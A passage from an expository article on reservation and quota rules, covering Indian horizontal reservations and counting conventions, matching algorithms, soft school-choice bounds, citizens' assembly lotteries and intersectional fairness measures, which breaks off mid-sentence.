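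Indian law does not settle whether counting should be one-to-all or one-to-one. Odisha requires one-to-all counting, according to Aygün and Turhan. In 2021, Sönmez and Yenmez had found no institution whose rules clearly adopted it. They argue that one-to-one counting is implicit when an employer announces a number of posts for each pairing of block and trait, such as "SC, women". That is a natural reading, though an employer could also mean the numbers as overlapping minimums.

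The counting convention affects how many disabled people an employer needs under the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act (2016). The Act reserves 4% of government posts for disabled people, and within that 1% for people with blindness or low vision. With 100 posts, one-to-all counting requires four disabled people, at least one of whom is blind or has low vision. Under one-to-one counting, the person who fills the 1% does not count towards the 4%, so the employer needs five. The Act reserves another 1% for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, which would raise the total to six. One-to-all counting fits the Act's wording better, since the Act places the smaller percentages within the larger one. There is no such wording for women and disabled people, and neither group is a subset of the other.

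Any selection that meets the floors under one-to-one counting also meets them under one-to-all, because each person still counts toward the floor they counted toward before. One-to-all counting therefore leaves the employer more freedom to follow the scores. If enough people qualify, one-to-one counting guarantees more beneficiaries, at least as many as all the floors added together. Aygün and Turhan stress that this comparison is between guaranteed minimums. If many women and disabled people have high scores, the two conventions may select the same people.

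As in the example of the 20 flats, separate floors for two groups can be met without giving a place to anyone who belongs to both, under either counting convention. One-to-all counting gives an employer a reason to prefer a disabled woman, because hiring her meets both floors at once. But after hiring her, the employer can stop looking for anyone else with either trait.

### Sönmez and Yenmez's matching rule

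One-to-one counting also requires a rule for which floor a person with two traits should fill. The four applicants below come from an example by Sönmez, with the scores of the top two swapped.

| Applicant | Score | Woman | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar | 100 | No | No |
| Amita | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Chandra | 80 | Yes | No |
| Debraj | 70 | No | Yes |

Of the three posts, one is reserved for a woman and one for a disabled person. If the employer fills the woman's post first, Amita takes it, Debraj gets the disability post, and Bhaskar gets the third. If the employer fills the disability post first, Amita takes that one and Chandra gets the woman's post. Both results meet both reservations, but in the first, Debraj gets a post and Chandra doesn't, even though she has the higher score.

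Always starting with disability would not solve the problem, because it would give the wrong answer whenever Debraj outscored Chandra. A fixed order can even miss a floor that the employer could have met. Suppose there are only two posts and Debraj has not applied. If Amita takes the woman's post, no disabled applicant is left for the disability post, and Bhaskar gets it. If Amita had taken the disability post instead, Chandra could have filled the woman's post.

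Sönmez and Yenmez avoid this by leaving the assignments open until the end:

1. Link each applicant to every reserved post for which he or she has the right trait.
2. Go down the list from the highest score. Accept an applicant if everyone accepted so far, plus this person, can each have a different linked post. People already accepted may move to another post, but they cannot lose their place.
3. When no more reserved posts can be filled in this way, give the remaining posts to the highest scorers left.

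In the three-post example, the rule first passes over Bhaskar because he has neither trait. It accepts Amita without assigning her to a particular post. It then accepts Chandra, because Amita can take the disability post, and Bhaskar gets the third post on his score.

The test in step 2 is a maximum bipartite matching problem, which means finding the largest number of pairs that can be formed between two sets, here people and posts, with each person and each post in at most one pair. Computers solve it quickly even for large numbers. To handle vertical reservations as well, the employer runs the whole procedure on the open block with all applicants, and then on each reserved block with the members of that block's group who still have no post.

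Within a block, the rule fills as many reserved posts as possible. Its highest scorer does at least as well as the highest scorer under any other rule that fills as many, and the same holds for the second-highest and so on down the list. This works because the sets of people who can each be given a different post form a matroid, the structure that also lets a greedy method work with nested groups.

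Sönmez and Yenmez extend their four requirements to people with several traits and prove that only this rule meets the extended requirements. They also show that applicants can never gain by hiding their caste or a trait.

It is less certain that Indian courts would insist on the rule. If an employer picked Debraj over Chandra, she could not simply claim his post, because he is disabled and she is not. She would have to argue that Amita should move. Sönmez thinks the reasoning in *Saurav Yadav* supports her, but he concedes that the point is not clear-cut. Chandra also might not know that Amita is disabled.

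### Aygün and Turhan's hierarchical rule

Aygün and Turhan keep one-to-all counting and restrict the groups instead. Their rule covers horizontal groups that are all nested or disjoint, such as the types of disability in the 2016 Act, or the posts that Tamil Nadu reserves for poor widows within its reservation for women. The floors of the groups inside a larger group must add up to no more than the larger group's own floor, and the floors of the outermost groups must fit within the number of posts. The rule then works outwards:

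1. For each group that contains no smaller group, select its highest scorers until its floor is met.
2. Move out to the next larger groups. Count everyone already selected, and add the highest scorers needed to make up any shortfall.
3. After the outermost groups, fill the remaining posts by score.

Suppose two of four posts are reserved for disabled people, and one of those two is for a blind person. The applicants, from highest score to lowest, are three people without a disability, a deaf person, a wheelchair user and a blind person. The rule selects the blind applicant, then the deaf applicant as the second disabled person, and then the top two scorers. One-to-one counting would require three disabled people, so the wheelchair user would replace the second-highest scorer.

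Aygün and Turhan prove that their rule selects higher scorers than any other valid selection, in the same place-by-place sense as before. They do this by turning any other valid selection into theirs through a series of swaps. Each swap made to fill a group's floor replaces one member of the group with a higher-scoring member. The swap doesn't change the number of people selected from any larger group containing this one, because both people belong to that larger group too. Smaller groups inside it have already met their floors with people who aren't part of the swap. The proof doesn't work if groups cross, because swapping a disabled woman for a higher-scoring woman could leave the employer with too few disabled people.

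Sönmez and Yenmez's rule has limited use in India because it can handle groups that cut across each other only by counting each person once. Any state that reserves posts for women has such groups, since the disability reservation applies nationwide.

### When one applicant's place depends on another's

Crossing groups make it harder to check whether the rules can be met. Under one-to-all counting, they also cause a different problem, which appears with only two floors.

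Suppose the same four applicants compete for two posts, with a floor of one woman and one disabled person. Amita meets both floors by herself, so the employer can give the other post to Bhaskar, the top scorer. If Amita withdraws, the only valid pair is Chandra and Debraj, and Bhaskar gets no post. He gets one only if a disabled woman is available to meet both floors. A different rule would not help, because Bhaskar and Amita beat every other valid pair on scores when all four apply, and there is only one valid pair without Amita.

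This violates economists' substitutes condition, which requires that anyone an institution selects from a pool still be selected when other people leave the pool. Bhaskar and Amita are complements, meaning that the selection of one can depend on the other being in the pool.

This may be only an oddity for a single employer, but it matters when several institutions select from the same applicants, because the standard method, deferred acceptance, relies on the substitutes condition. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1962. All applicants apply to their first choice. Each institution provisionally keeps the set it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, and this continues until there are no more rejections. If the condition holds, anyone an institution rejects would still be rejected after more people apply, so it never wants to reverse a rejection.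 The result is then stable, meaning that no institution and group of applicants would all prefer an arrangement with each other to their assignments.

Aygün and Turhan construct a case in which no stable result exists. In it, a ministry has the two posts with floors, and a railway has one post without a floor. The railway ranks Bhaskar above Amita. Amita prefers the railway, Bhaskar prefers the ministry, and Chandra and Debraj want only the ministry.

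Amita applies to the railway, and the others apply to the ministry. The ministry keeps Chandra and Debraj to meet its floors and rejects Bhaskar. He applies to the railway, which drops Amita for him, so she applies to the ministry. She can meet both floors herself, so the ministry would now take Bhaskar back, and he prefers it to the railway. But if he returns, the railway has an empty post, which Amita prefers to the ministry. If she takes it, the ministry needs both Chandra and Debraj again and rejects Bhaskar again.

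Aygün and Turhan show that no stable assignment exists by checking the possible assignments one by one, since the cycle alone does not prove it. Whether Amita is at the railway, at the ministry or without a job, someone has a reason to move and an institution is willing to take them.

Nesting removes the problem because one person can always replace another. Suppose the two floors are for disabled people and, within them, blind people. A blind applicant counts toward both, as Amita did. If she withdraws, the next blind applicant also counts toward both, since every blind applicant counts as disabled. If there is no other blind applicant, the employer needs at most one more disabled person to replace her. Either way, nobody else loses a post, whereas replacing Amita took two people and so Bhaskar lost his.

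One-to-one counting also avoids the problem. With two posts, the employer picks Amita and Chandra when all four apply, and Chandra and Debraj when Amita withdraws. Bhaskar misses out both times, so his chances no longer depend on whether Amita applies. This is one reason Sönmez and Yenmez favour counting each person once. However, the top scorer loses a post that one-to-all counting would have given him.

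How often this would happen in practice is unknown. Aygün and Turhan show that whenever two groups cross, and someone belongs to neither, some combination of applicants, scores and floors causes the failure, but not that every combination does. If enough women and disabled people score highly, the employer can meet the floors just by hiring in order of score.

### Several institutions and two kinds of place

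India assigns many university places and civil service jobs centrally. The usual procedures can offer one applicant two places, even when the reserved groups don't cut across each other. Officials first offer the open places at all institutions by score, and then the reserved ones. A high-scoring Scheduled Caste (SC) applicant may get an open place at one medical college and an SC place at another that she prefers. She takes the SC place, and the officials have to find someone else for the open one.

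The Supreme Court has given contradictory answers about who should get a vacated place. In a 2010 case about government jobs, it gave the vacated places to general-category applicants. In a 2018 case about medical colleges, it gave them to applicants from the same reserved group as the person who had left. Either answer can create justified envy, because the highest-scoring person who wants the place could belong to any group. Sönmez found 959 cases on such moves in the Supreme Court and high courts by November 2024.

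Deferred acceptance handles these moves automatically, because every vacancy or rejection leads to new offers until nobody has a reason to move. Sönmez proposes running deferred acceptance with each institution using the matching rule to choose among its applicants. The combined procedure satisfies his and Yenmez's requirements across institutions and gives applicants no reason to misstate their preferences.

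Aygün and Turhan prove a similar result for their rule with nested groups, and let applicants express preferences over the type of place as well as the institution. Under existing procedures, applicants rank only institutions. An OBC applicant who prefers college A to college B is considered for an open place at A, then an OBC place at A, and only then an open place at B. If she would rather have an open place at B than an OBC place at A, she can express that preference only by hiding her caste.

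Some applicants care which kind of place they get, because a reserved place may bring a scholarship or a fee waiver but can also carry a stigma. In a survey at one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, cited by Aygün and Turhan (2020), 21% of SC and ST students found their fellow students hostile, compared with none in the general category. Aygün and Turhan's mechanism lets applicants rank each kind of place at each institution separately. With these rankings, it is the only stable mechanism in which nobody gains by misreporting, and it leaves no justified envy.

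### The 50% ceiling, poverty and women's seats

*Indra Sawhney* also capped reservations at 50% of places. The national reservations for SC, ST and OBC total 49.5%, which leaves almost no room to add another vertical group or increase an existing group's share. Horizontal reservations don't count toward the cap, because they apply inside the blocks. The cap doesn't limit how many people from reserved groups get in, since they can also win open places.

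A 2022 Karnataka law raised the state's SC reservation from 15% to 17% and its ST reservation from 3% to 7%, which took the total from 50% to 56%, above the 50% ceiling. The state's High Court struck down the increases on 12 October 2026, as The Pioneer's *Karnataka High Court strikes down enhanced SC, ST quota, cites 50% ceiling* (2026) reported. The state government said it would consider an appeal to the Supreme Court. If the ruling stands, Karnataka would have to cut the OBC reservation from 32% to 26% to give SC and ST applicants their larger shares.

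The 10% reservation for Economically Weaker Sections takes the national total to 59.5%, which is over the ceiling. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld it by three votes to two in *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022). The majority treated the ceiling as applying only to reservations for SC, ST and OBC.

People of any caste can be poor, but a poor person from a Scheduled Caste (SC) cannot claim the reservation for economically weaker sections (EWS). Keeping the vertical groups separate in this way makes the arithmetic easy, but it also means that a poor SC applicant gets no priority over a rich one within the SC block. Brazil's low-income quotas, by contrast, are open to poor students of every race.

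A 2023 constitutional amendment reserves for women a third of the seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, and in the state assemblies, including a third of the seats already reserved for SC and ST members. An employer can meet a floor by moving people up a list, but a seat in the Lok Sabha belongs to a constituency, so somebody has to decide in which constituencies only women may stand. The reservation has not yet taken effect, because the amendment postpones it until constituencies are redrawn after a new census.

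In 2026 the government tried to bring forward the redrawing of constituencies with a bill that would also have enlarged the Lok Sabha. The bill failed to win the necessary two-thirds majority, according to Choudhury's *Supreme Court seeks Centre’s response on plea to implement Women’s Reservation Act*. On 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition seeking to have the reservation in force for the 2029 election, using census figures from 2001 or 2011. According to the petition, women currently hold about 13.6% of Lok Sabha seats.

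## When not every rule can be met: soft limits and lotteries

The Center for Climate Assemblies recruited a citizens' panel of 75 people with exact targets on four attributes, but no selection from its 825 volunteers could meet them all. The Center had ranked the targets by importance. When Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) later used the same data in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, they loosened the least important target by the smallest amount that made a valid panel possible.

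Without such a ranking, an institution has to decide who bears the shortfall. The housing office had to give 14 of its 20 flats to women and 14 to minority applicants, but it had only five minority women to count towards both quotas. The two quotas could therefore add up to at most 25, so the office had to cut 3 from the total of 28. It had to choose whether to cut the quota for women, the quota for minority applicants or both.

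An institution can also decide in advance how to relax its rules. It can treat floors as priorities instead of absolute requirements, let each total miss its target by a few places, or leave part of the outcome to chance. In the earlier example with two places and four candidates, no pair balanced gender, race and region. The institution could toss a coin to choose between A and B, who are both women, and C and D, who are both men. Each candidate would have an even chance, and race and region would balance every time. Gender would balance only on average, because every panel would be all women or all men.

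### Aziz's rule for committees

In *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, Aziz (2018) proposes a rule that always returns a committee, even if no committee can meet every floor. Each member counts towards the floor for every trait they have (one-to-all counting).

1. While places remain and some floor is unmet, add the highest-ranked candidate with a missing trait.
2. Fill any places left over in order of rank.
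3. Swap a member for an outsider whenever this reduces the shortfall on one floor without creating or increasing a shortfall on another. Repeat until no such swap exists.
4. Swap in any outsider who has justified envy of a lower-ranked member. The envy is justified if the committee has more people than it needs with each trait that the member has and the outsider lacks. Repeat until nobody has justified envy.

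Aziz's example, with labels added, has a committee of two, with floors of one woman, two northerners and one disabled person. The candidates, from highest rank to lowest, are a southern man, a southern woman, a northern man and a northern woman. None is disabled. Step 1 selects the southern woman and then the northern man. Step 3 replaces the southern woman with the northern woman, which keeps one woman and adds a second northerner. Step 4 changes nothing, because the committee needs both northerners. The final committee misses only the disability floor, which no committee could have met.

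Aziz wants the final committee to have two properties. Type optimality means that replacing one member with one outsider would not bring the committee closer to its floors, and justified envy-freeness means that no outsider has a complaint of the kind in step 4. Type optimality does not cover exchanges of several people at once. Checking whether such an exchange would help is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the committee problem with hard floors.

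The rule does guarantee the second property, but Aziz's proof of the first has a gap. Aziz argues that step 4 preserves type optimality because its swaps never increase a shortfall. They don't, but they can make a new improvement possible after step 3 has finished. Suppose a committee of two has a floor of one for each of four traits:

| Rank | Woman | Northerner | Disabled | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
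| 1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

Step 1 can take candidates 1 and 2, and step 3 can then replace 2 with 4, which leaves only the floor for under-30s unmet. No single swap improves on this. In step 4, candidate 3 replaces candidate 4, because 3 ranks higher and has all of 4's traits. Swapping candidate 1 for candidate 5 would now meet all four floors, but the rule has already stopped. Returning to step 3 after each swap in step 4 fixes this. The process still ends, because every swap either lowers the total shortfall or brings in a higher-ranked candidate without raising it.

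### Soft floors in school choice

Many public school systems let families rank schools while trying to keep each school mixed. The economist Fuhito Kojima showed in 2012 that a hard cap on majority pupils can leave every minority pupil worse off, because a majority pupil shut out of one school by the cap may apply to another and take a minority pupil's place there.

*School choice with controlled choice constraints* (Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues, 2014) showed that with hard floors and caps, a fair and non-wasteful assignment may not exist. (An assignment is wasteful if a place stays empty even though a pupil would prefer it and could take it within the rules.) With soft bounds, a school gives a group priority until the group reaches its floor, and puts it last once it reaches its cap. No place has to stay empty, and a fair and non-wasteful assignment always exists. The survey *Allocating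 Students to Schools* (2025) prefers soft bounds for this reason, but acknowledges that they may not produce the intended mix.

In *Controlled School Choice with Soft Bounds and Overlapping Types*, Kurata, Hamada and colleagues (2017) extended soft bounds to pupils who belong to several groups. They considered treating every combination as a separate group, but thought it impractical to set a sensible target for each. If one pupil can count towards several floors, there may be no stable assignment even when the floors are soft, which is the problem the ministry and the railway faced in the previous section. They therefore used one-to-one counting and a version of deferred acceptance in which pupils apply for a particular kind of place at a particular school. Each school first fills the places reserved for each group with the highest-priority applicants for that kind of place. It then fills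 its other places with the highest-priority applicants who remain, whichever kind they applied for.

The resulting assignment is always stable, every pupil likes it at least as much as any other stable assignment, and nobody gains by misreporting preferences. If one school raises its target for a group, at least one member of that group ends up no worse off. This is a weak guarantee, but Kojima showed that a hard cap can't provide even that.

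Each kind of place can also have its own priority order, such as family income for one and exam marks for another, whereas Sönmez and Yenmez's matching rule for India needs a single order within each block. But because pupils choose the kind of place they apply for, a school can't make room by moving someone with two claims from one reserved place to another.

### Two reserves in Chile's schools

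Chile's national school admissions system has this routing problem. Oversubscribed schools give priority to disadvantaged pupils until they make up 15% of the intake, and some academically demanding schools also reserve places for high achievers. The two reserves rank pupils differently. The system's designers built on work by Kurata and colleagues and treated each kind of place as a separate small school, with pupils applying to these schools in a set order.

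Suppose a school reserves one place for high achievers and one for disadvantaged pupils, and admits two high achievers, only one of whom is disadvantaged. If the disadvantaged pupil takes the place for high achievers, the other pupil gets the place for disadvantaged pupils, so only one reserved place goes to someone it was meant for. If the pupils swapped, both places would go to someone they were meant for.

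In *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez (2026) rebuilt the system from public data and reproduced all 3,795,168 published assignments from 2017 to 2025. They found 127 cases in which a programme ran both reserves in a given year. Among the applicants to these programmes who qualified for at least one reserve, 35.1% qualified for both. In 25 of these cases, the programme used fewer reserved places than it could have, with a total shortfall of 285 places.

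Most of this shortfall made no difference to who got in. For 264 of the 285 places, admitting a rejected pupil would not have helped, and the programme needed only to relabel the pupils it had. But the result depends heavily on the order in which pupils try the reserves, which Chilean law doesn't specify. With the order reversed, 104 of the 127 cases fall short, by a total of 962 places, and up to 591 of those could have gone to rejected pupils.

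Doğan and colleagues propose a rule that commits a pupil to a reserve only if the school can still fill as many reserved places as possible. It removes the shortfall under either order. With the current order, it would have changed an applicant's assigned programme only 89 times in nine years.

Under the new rule, switching the order of the reserves still changes 1,185 assignments. Of the affected pupils who qualify for only one reserve, more than 81% do better when the other reserve comes first. This is because pupils who qualify for both tend to take places in the first reserve, which leaves more places in the second for pupils who qualify only for that one.

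### Missing every target by a bounded amount

Soft floors don't limit how far a group can fall short. *Near-feasible Fair Allocations in Two-sided Markets* instead allows small errors everywhere but caps each one. Suppose a city has to give every pupil a place at one school and wants to share the places at popular schools fairly among groups. The city first solves the problem as if pupils could be divided between schools, which is computationally easy. It can define a fair solution as one that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' benefits.

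The city then rounds the fractions with the same kind of algorithm used in the apportionment method described earlier. Here the algorithm preserves each school's capacity as well as each group's total.

Let α*ᵢ* be the tolerance for attribute *i*, and δ the number of extra pupils that any school may have to take. The rounding always succeeds if the sum of 1/(α*ᵢ* + 1) over all attributes, plus 1/(δ + 2), is at most 1/2. If a group's benefit is the number of popular places it gets, the group then misses its target by less than α*ᵢ* places.

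The limit is 1/2 because each pupil who still needs rounding is split between at least two schools, and one equation requires that pupil's fractions to add up to one. There can therefore be up to half as many pupil equations as unknowns, which leaves the other half for the equations on groups and schools.

The table gives the tolerance α that the condition allows if it is the same for every attribute.

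| Attributes | Up to 4 extra pupils per school | Up to 2 | Up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Three | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Four | 11 | 15 | 23 |

None of these limits depends on how many pupils or schools there are, or on how many values an attribute has. Earlier work by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues covered a single attribute and limited the total number of extra places, but not the number at any one school.

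Groups within the same attribute must not overlap. Groups defined by a full combination of attributes never overlap, so a city can add these combinations as one more attribute. With three ordinary attributes, the city could then keep the error for every combined group below 3 places if it accepted errors of up to 23 places for single-attribute groups and up to 6 extra pupils per school. An error of 23 places may be negligible in a large city, but an error of two could leave a combined group that was due two places with none.

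Some error is unavoidable in both group shares and school capacities. Suppose many pupils, each forming a group of one, want the only place at the same school. A proportional solution gives each of them a fraction of the place, but a place can't be divided, so giving every group at least its share would mean admitting them all. In other cases, keeping strictly to the schools' capacities can leave a whole group with no places.

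### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

Most citizens' assemblies treat their quotas as hard limits and use a lottery to choose among the panels that meet them. Panel members can have real influence. Two Irish assemblies, for example, led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion.

Typically only 2–5% of people accept an invitation to volunteer, and graduates accept more often than others. Quotas correct this imbalance on the panel but give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 200 of 300 volunteers have a degree, and a panel of 30 must include 10 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 5% chance of a place, and each non-graduate has a 20% chance.

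Older selection programs picked people one at a time, avoiding anyone who seemed likely to break a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues studied one called LEGACY, which the Sortition Foundation in the UK used, and replaced it with LEXIMIN. LEXIMIN makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on:

1. Start with a few valid panels, and find the probabilities for drawing each of them that make the volunteers' chances as equal as possible in this sense.
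2. Use an integer program to find another valid panel that would improve the chances most, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat both steps until no further panel would help.
4. Draw one panel from the list with the final probabilities.

The method is practical because a short list of panels is always enough to reach the best possible chances. Flanigan and colleagues compared the two programs on ten real panels, including these five:

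| Organiser | Volunteers | Places | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY (at most) | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

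In nine of the ten panels, LEGACY gave some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the median panel, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than the lowest chance LEXIMIN gave anyone.

The people LEGACY neglected tended to have several traits that were each overrepresented among the volunteers. Their odds of being chosen from that pool were often 100 times lower than average, too low for a greater willingness to volunteer to make up the difference. People accept invitations about 2–5% of the time, so even someone who always accepted would volunteer only 20–50 times as often.

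By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels. Germany later used the algorithm for its citizens' assembly on nutrition, according to *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024). For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 panels and publicly drew a three-digit number from lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 they were on.

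### Do the panels include combined groups?

As with the 20 flats, a panel can have the right numbers of women and young people but too few young women (*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, 2020). Flanigan and colleagues checked groups defined by two traits on one panel, the Sortition Foundation's in the table. They found that LEGACY and LEXIMIN represented these groups about equally accurately, and saw no reason to think that LEGACY excluded such groups. The people LEGACY neglected had an unlucky combination of many traits.

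De Azevedo and Gölz provide broader evidence with a program that makes every valid panel equally likely. On 39 real selection problems, its panels contained more distinct combinations of traits than LEXIMIN's, and one trait predicted another less well. However, individuals' chances of selection are less equal. Across 47 problems, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN.

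A second version of the program tries to match each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN but is otherwise as random as possible. Its panels had about 10% more distinct combinations than LEXIMIN's, almost as many as the fully random version's. So equal chances and varied panels are compatible, and LEXIMIN's lower diversity probably comes from how it builds its short list. But the second version is slow and solved only 48 of the 86 problems in the full collection.

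The short list also matters for attributes without a quota. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas on one attribute and reran the programs, LEXIMIN often had no chance of meeting the removed quotas, because no panel on its list met them. A draw from all valid panels could still meet them.

These measures show how varied a panel is, but not whether each combined group gets its proportional share. Organisers often don't know that share, because population figures for detailed combinations may not exist. To guarantee a combined group a place, organisers need to set a quota for it. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) suggests choosing a few combinations, for instance by setting quotas for gender and race together and a separate one for income.

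A panel usually has too few places to cover every combination of attributes. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) suggests that permanent assemblies, which convene a series of panels, could represent large groups on every panel and smaller ones over time. This would help small groups in the long run, but some panels would still make decisions without a member from a given small group.

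Someone also has to choose which attributes to constrain. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies this choice with two survey experiments in which people say which of two possible panel members would better represent them.

Dropouts can also upset the quotas, because some groups lose more members than others. Some organisers recruit extra people from groups where they expect dropouts, according to *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) proposes accounting for this risk in the original draw by choosing a panel that should stay close to its quotas after people leave.

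### Changing the score weights

All of these methods start from a fixed ranking or pool of volunteers. An institution that ranks people by a weighted score can instead change the weights until the top *k* people meet its floors and caps. Everyone is then scored by the same formula, which may carry less legal risk than adjusting the results by group.

*Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* gives the example of a college that weights school grades and SAT scores equally. Its top 500 applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but it wants at least 200 women and 50 Black applicants. An algorithm searches for the weights closest to the original ones that meet both minimums, and might find 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for the SAT. If small changes meet the minimum for women but not the one for Black applicants, the college may have to accept a larger change, such as 0.6 and 0.4. The college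 can also set a separate minimum for Black women.

"Nearest" can refer to the weights or to the quality of the people selected. To measure quality, the college adds up the selected applicants' scores under the original weights. In an example with two places, moving from equal weights to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers this total from 1.45 to 1.425, a loss of 1.7%. This measure can also help the college find weights that still work after a slight change.

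Ties make the search harder. If several applicants tie for the last places, the college must check whether any way of choosing among them meets the floors. When everyone ties, this is the same as the committee problem, so with many groups the search is NP-hard even for two scoring measures. It remains manageable when the numbers of places and groups are both small.

There may also be no weights that meet every floor. With two measures, the college can adjust only their relative weight, however many floors it has to meet. If 500 applicants beat every Black woman in the pool on both grades and SAT scores, no weighting will admit a Black woman. Weights that meet every floor this year may miss some next year, when different people apply.

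## Equal selection rates for every combined group

Floors and caps suit an institution with a set number of places to give out. A bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is high enough has no set number of loans, and the mix of its applicants changes from month to month. Rules for models that score people therefore tend to concern selection rates. The simplest rule would give every combined group the same rate. Exact equality is rarely possible (a group of seven can't have a rate of 40%), so researchers measure how far a model is from it.

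### Three measures of inequality

Suppose a bank's model approves 400 of 1,000 applicants, an overall rate of 40%.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Selection rate | Gap from 40% | Gap × share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 500 | 210 | 42% | 2 points | 0.010 |
| Majority women | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Minority men | 80 | 28 | 35% | 5 points | 0.004 |
| Minority women | 20 | 2 | 10% | 30 points | 0.006 |

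The 10% rate is not visible when each attribute is considered separately. The selection rate is 38.6% for women and 41.0% for men, and 30% for minority applicants and 41.1% for majority applicants.

The worst-case ratio divides the lowest rate by the highest. With *r*(*g*) for the rate of group *g*,

worst-case ratio = min *r*(*g*) / max *r*(*g*) = 10% / 42% = 0.24.

A ratio of 1 means that all the rates are equal.

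Differential fairness, which James Foulds and colleagues proposed, limits the logarithm of the ratio between any two groups:

|log(*r*(*g*) / *r*(*h*))| ≤ ε for all groups *g* and *h*.

The smallest ε that the bank's model satisfies is log(42/10), or 1.44. A model with equal approval rates for every combined group would have an ε of 0. For approvals alone, ε is the worst-case ratio on a logarithmic scale.

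The third measure takes account of size. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, the paper that introduced that term, compare each group's rate with the overall rate *r* and multiply the gap by the group's share of applicants, *s*(*g*):

*s*(*g*) × |*r*(*g*) − *r*| ≤ γ for every group *g*.

The bank's largest weighted gap is 0.010, both for majority men, who are 2 points above average, and for minority applicants as a whole. Minority women are 30 points below average, but they are so few that their weighted gap is only 0.006. If γ were 0.01, the bank would pass. With an overall rate of 40%, it could reject every member of a group that made up less than 2.5% of applicants and still pass, because 0.025 × 0.4 is 0.01.

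*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* gives another way to read this measure. Dividing the weighted gap by both the overall approval and rejection rates gives the difference between a group's share of approved applicants and its share of rejected applicants. Minority women are 0.5% of approved applicants and 3% of rejected applicants, a difference of 2.5 points. For majority men, the difference is 4.2 points. The difference for a small group can never be large, however badly the bank treats that group.

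Kearns and colleagues chose the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate the selection rate of a very small group. The usual objection is that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

The two ratio measures have the opposite weakness. They don't account for group size, so one more approval among the 20 minority women would raise the worst-case ratio from 0.24 to 0.36. They also depend only on the highest and lowest rates, so the rate for minority men could fall from 35% to 10% without changing either measure. If a group has no approvals, ε is infinite.

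Ratios also depend on which outcome the bank counts. The rejection rates for minority women and majority men are 90% and 58%, which gives a ratio of 0.64 instead of 0.24. A welfare agency that investigates 4% of one group and 1% of another has a ratio of 0.25 if it counts the people it investigates, and 0.97 if it counts the people it doesn't. Some versions of differential fairness deal with this by taking the worst value over all outcomes.

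A selection rate also doesn't show whether the bank approved the people who would repay. If the bank can later find out who repaid, it can compare error rates instead. The true positive rate is the fraction the bank approves among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the fraction it approves among people who would default. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended differential fairness to both rates.

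They also prove that a limit of ε on every full combination carries over to single attributes and partial combinations. The theorem's limit of ε is correct for all these rates, because a single-attribute rate is an average of combined-group rates, although the surrounding text gives a weaker limit of 2ε. Limits on the weighted gap don't carry over in the same way, because larger groups have larger weights. The bank's gap for all minority applicants (0.010) equals the sum of the gaps for minority men and minority women, so a rule about single attributes must be checked separately.

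### Levelling down

All three measures compare groups with each other or with the average, so the bank could also satisfy them by lowering approval rates, even to zero. If it cut every group's rate to 10%, all three would show perfect equality, but the bank would approve only 100 people and no minority woman would be better off.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) connects this with the levelling-down objection in moral philosophy. A strict egalitarian cares only about how people fare relative to one another, and so would prefer everyone to be equally badly off than to have different levels of welfare. In the paper's example, some passengers must go overboard for the others to survive. Equality requires that nobody does, so they all die. The philosopher Campbell Brown replies that proponents of the objection must first explain what it means for one state to be better than another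 "in a respect". An egalitarian can agree that the outcome in which everyone dies is worse overall and still think its equality has some value.

Equal selection rates can't make everyone worse off when the number of places is fixed. If the bank had to make exactly 400 loans, each group would have a rate of 40%. Minority women would gain 6 loans and minority men 4, while majority men would lose 10. But fixing the number of places doesn't prevent levelling down in accuracy, because an institution can select the same number of people as before and still equalise true positive rates by making more mistakes about the group it judges most accurately.

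*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two models. The first has a true positive rate of 50% for the worst-off group and 60% for the best-off, and the second has 65% and 95%. The second is better for both groups, but the first counts as fairer under differential fairness because its ε is lower (0.18 against 0.38).

Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, adds a term for how well the worst-off group does. If *w* is the lowest rate in any group and *b* is the highest,

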